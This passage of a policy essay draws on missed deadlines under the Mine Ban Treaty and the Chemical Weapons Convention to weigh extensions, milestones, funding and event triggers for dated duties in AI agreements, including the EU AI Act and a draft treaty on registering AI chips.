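The members reaffirmed the 2025 goal in Oslo in 2019 and backed it with a five-year action plan. In November 2024, at Siem Reap in Cambodia, they adopted its successor, the Siem Reap-Angkor Action Plan, which sets objectives for 2025 to 2029. Katrin Atkins, a *Landmine Monitor* researcher, said that "2030 seems to be the new 2025" (UN News, 2025). The extension requests support this remark, since six of the ten states whose deadlines fell on 31 December 2025 asked to move them to 31 December 2030, a year after the new plan ends.

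## What the clearance record implies for dated duties in AI agreements

Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, takes lessons for AI weapons from the campaign that produced the Mine Ban Treaty. No author seems to have applied the treaty's clearance deadlines to AI, so the argument that follows is a new inference. It has four premises:

1. AI agreements will contain dated duties.
2. Parties miss dates when they do not know how much work there is, lack money, or do not control what they have to deal with.
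3. Dated duties in AI agreements share those conditions.
4. Drafters who know this can write better terms than those of the Mine Ban Treaty.

### Dated duties in AI rules and drafts

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages on set dates. Although it is a law rather than a treaty, the member governments helped write it and must carry out much of it. Its "high-risk" rules cover AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring (listed in Annex III) and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I).

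Companies were due to comply with the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for products to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, puts the two delays at 16 and 12 months. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

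The law firm CMS attributes the EU AI Act's delay to late technical standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The guidance was due on 2 February 2026, and FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, citing Euractiv, counts this as the second deadline that the European Commission missed. After public bodies fell behind, lawmakers gave companies more time.

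The EU's postponement goes further than an extension under the Mine Ban Treaty. A state with a new clearance deadline must still clear its land as soon as possible, whereas the Annex III duties don't apply until December 2027.

Draft AI treaties set much tighter deadlines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one such draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Each party would have 120 days to find every large cluster of AI chips on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. A cluster counts as large if its capacity exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

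Some drafters tie duties to a threshold instead of a date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty whose oversight duties begin when a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power. Dated duties are still likely in AI agreements, but drafters can choose how many to include.

### Chemical weapons: richer parties, known stocks

Poverty and war explain many missed clearance deadlines, and neither would hinder the main parties to an AI agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to how such parties behave, because the United States and Russia held the largest declared stockpiles.

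The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and gave its first members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, it capped extensions, allowing none past 29 April 2012. Russia and the United States both received extensions to that day and missed it. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years after its original deadline.

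Neither Russia nor the United States had to search for its declared weapons, which sat in guarded depots. Russia started late, largely for lack of money, and foreign governments helped pay for its destruction plants. The American delay is more telling because the United States had the money, a full list of its weapons and physical control of them. It still ran late because it had not settled how to destroy them or where the public would accept the work. People living near the depots feared the smoke from incinerators, and Congress ordered the army to look for other methods. The last two plants, in Colorado and Kentucky, opened many years later than planned.

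India and South Korea, with much smaller stocks, finished within their extended deadlines. So the premise holds, but its list of causes should also include disputes over methods and local opposition. A wealthy democracy may be especially prone to both.

The late countries eventually finished destroying their weapons. In December 2011, when it was clear that these countries would miss the final deadline, the members required them to continue the destruction under inspection, set planned completion dates and report on progress, but imposed no penalty. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

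### Which AI duties resemble mine clearance

Registering AI chips is partly like accounting for stockpiled mines and partly like finding buried ones. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the largest data centres within days or weeks, because these use so much power and companies often announce them. They think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A government could register most of its computing power quickly and still not know whether the list was complete, just as a state that has cleared its known minefields may not know whether others remain.

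Moving the chips could take longer than finding them, since parties might have to build new data-centre space first. The 120-day limit leaves little time to do that.

Other duties would depend on technology that engineers have not finished. To monitor chips remotely, parties would need secure mechanisms on the chips. Scher and colleagues' best estimate for developing good ones is two to five years, with weaker versions possible within months. A treaty that required remote monitoring by a fixed date would therefore set a deadline for completing this research.

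A government that has to pass a law or appoint inspectors, by contrast, knows what it has to do and controls the means. When it does these things late, as happened with the appointment of national authorities in the EU, low priority is the more likely cause. Low priority also contributed to some missed clearance deadlines.

**Companies would do much of the work.** This differs from mine clearance, and the effects are mixed. A charity that clears mines wants them gone, while an AI company may profit from every month of delay. But governments have more power over companies than treaty members have over each other. They can fine a company, shut it out of a market or, as Scher and colleagues note of the United States, take over property and pay for it. Companies can also act fast when they choose. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports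 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment.

The parties to an AI agreement would be rich, which removes one cause of delay, but the American chemical weapons programme and the AI Act both show that other causes are enough to delay compliance. Wealth may matter less than public pressure. Kamnerdrat points out that people could see what landmines did, while the harm from autonomous weapons is still a prediction. A government that falls behind on an AI register may have no one to answer to, whereas one that falls behind on mine clearance has to answer to injured citizens.

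**Mined land stays where it is, while AI changes.** The objection is correct, and it makes delay in an AI agreement more serious.

### What a one-year extension would span

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. If that pace held, it would double about 3.3 times in a year (12 ÷ 3.6). By the end of a one-year extension, AI could therefore complete tasks about ten times (2^3.3) as long as at the start.

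| Length of delay | Doublings | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 120 days, the limit for the draft treaty's chip register | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 |
| 16 months, the EU's delay for Annex III uses | 4.4 | 22 |

Angola's latest clearance extension was for five years. An extension of that length in an AI agreement would span nearly 17 doublings if the trend held. Nobody should trust the trend that far ahead, so the parties couldn't know what kind of AI the extension would cover.

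The calculation behind the tenfold figure is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error of 10 per cent either way would put the one-year multiple between 8 and 13. The horizons were much less certain, but an error that scales them all equally doesn't change the multiple.

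It is less clear what a tenfold rise in time horizon means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples can represent unequal progress. A longer time horizon suggests how much work a model could do without supervision, but it does not measure danger.

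The calculation also assumes that development continues during the extension. A treaty that restricted training and research as well would slow it. A cap on computing power alone would not stop it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

Where AI development continues, delay can increase the work that remains. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder and more expensive as models improve, and perhaps impossible. Inspectors who arrive a year late may bring tests designed for much weaker systems. A mine-affected state faces a similar problem when armed groups lay new mines during its extension, but with AI the work would normally grow during a delay. Better AI might help officials draft standards or check registers, though a government could hardly plan on that.

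### Drafting options and their costs

**Short, conditional extensions** require a late party to return and explain the delay while the other members can still act. The Mine Ban Treaty allows extensions of up to ten years at a time. For AI, a few months would make more sense. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, partly because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. At the pace of progress METR reports, a similar limit on extensions would keep AI capabilities from much more than doubling between decisions.

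Frequent reviews take up officials' time, and the members would need a body that met far more often than once a year. Finke also warns that outside groups can lobby around the scheduled end of a limit, and each renewal would give them another chance. Conditions on an extension also need consequences for members that break them. The Chemical Weapons Convention required reports every 90 days during an extension and let its executive council set conditions. Its members could follow the American and Russian delays closely, but they could not prevent them.

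**Interim milestones** reveal delays before the final deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven. Russia missed the 1 per cent mark in 2000, seven years before its original final deadline. Scher and colleagues describe a similar schedule for chips, in which parties would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30.

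They warn, however, that stages give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters. A party can also meet a milestone without doing the hard part. Mine-affected states have reported large areas of land as released after correcting their databases, and a party to an AI treaty could reach 95 per cent of known computing power by registering a few enormous sites.

**Funded plans** would help poorer parties and pay for shared inspectors. Mine clearance relies on voluntary aid, but donors moved aid to Ukraine and the United States froze its aid in 2025. Scher and colleagues would require contributions from the members of the treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China. Required contributions are steadier than voluntary ones, but the two rivals could leave the inspectorate short of money by withholding them. Funding also does little for a party that cannot find its chips,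 and it may reward a government for overstating the cost.

A restriction that stays in force until a duty is met shifts the harm of delay onto the party that owes the duty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a factory without acceptable tracking must stop making AI chips until the tracking is in place. If inspectors cannot verify how chips are used, the owner must switch them off. The draft needs no completion date for either duty, because the party that wants to make or use chips has a strong reason to finish the work.

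The Mine Ban Treaty has a weak form of this. States must fence mined land until they clear it, which protects civilians during the delay and costs the government little. Switching off a data centre would cost its owner a great deal, even if the owner had done everything right and the inspectors were late. The threat of a shutdown would also give the owner a strong motive to fake compliance. Some governments would refuse to join on these terms, or would leave when the first large site was switched off.

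Under Article IV of the version of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a training run counts as approved if the inspectors don't answer within 30 days. But the inspectors can extend this deadline by giving notice, as often as they like, and the states in the treaty can only appeal against excessive delays. Drafters who try to protect parties from slow officials can easily recreate the unlimited extension.

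**Duties triggered by an event** fall due more often when AI development speeds up, without any amendment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for American legislation that include such duties. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so the law he proposes would bind his own company. Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. A model with significantly greater capabilities would also trigger a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which its developer could not use it to improve later models.

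Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay automation. Lifland works at the project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Under the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer could release a series of modest upgrades and never trigger it.

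Somebody therefore has to judge whether the event has happened, which isn't necessary with a fixed date. Finke describes this as a trade-off between verifiability and accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real risk. A fixed date is the easiest to verify. For agreements that limit AI, Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

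In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an event trigger for the EU's high-risk duties, which would start once standards and other support were available, with final dates as a backstop. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines* reports that the Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but missing standards were a main reason for postponing the duties. If the standards are still not ready in December 2027, lawmakers will have to choose between enforcing unclear rules and moving the date again.

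### Whether extensions hold a treaty together

Defenders of generous extensions say that they keep late states in a treaty and reporting to the other members. The mine record supports them on the main point, because states with extensions keep filing reports and plans, and none of the five states that left the treaty had a clearance deadline. The two largest possessors of chemical weapons also stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention after missing their 2012 deadline, accepted inspectors and finished destroying their stocks. Expelling or punishing them would not have destroyed the weapons sooner.

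Critics answer that each extension leads the parties to treat deadlines as optional. Most mine-affected states have had at least one extension, and Cambodia planned to clear land more slowly once it decided to request another, though perhaps only because its remaining land was harder to clear. But the Chemical Weapons Convention's strict time limit worked no better, since two powerful members overran it by five and eleven years.

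The two views conflict less than they seem to, because leniency affects whether a state stays in the treaty, while the lesson about dates concerns how hard it works as a member. Members of the Ottawa Convention could reasonably put membership first. Delay still injures people, but in most places a fenced minefield is no larger a year later. In an AI agreement, the same patience would do more harm if capabilities rose tenfold in that year. Its members would do better to excuse the late party from blame, keep it reporting, and hold back whatever the unfinished safeguard was meant to make safe.

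Powerful states might not accept that. Finke assumes that little besides reputation would hold a great power to an AI agreement, and argues that a party is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. If so, a strict rule could drive away the members whose delay matters most. Drafters could lower the risk by restricting only the activity that the missing safeguard covers, such as training runs at an unregistered site. A late party would then lose only part of its AI programme.
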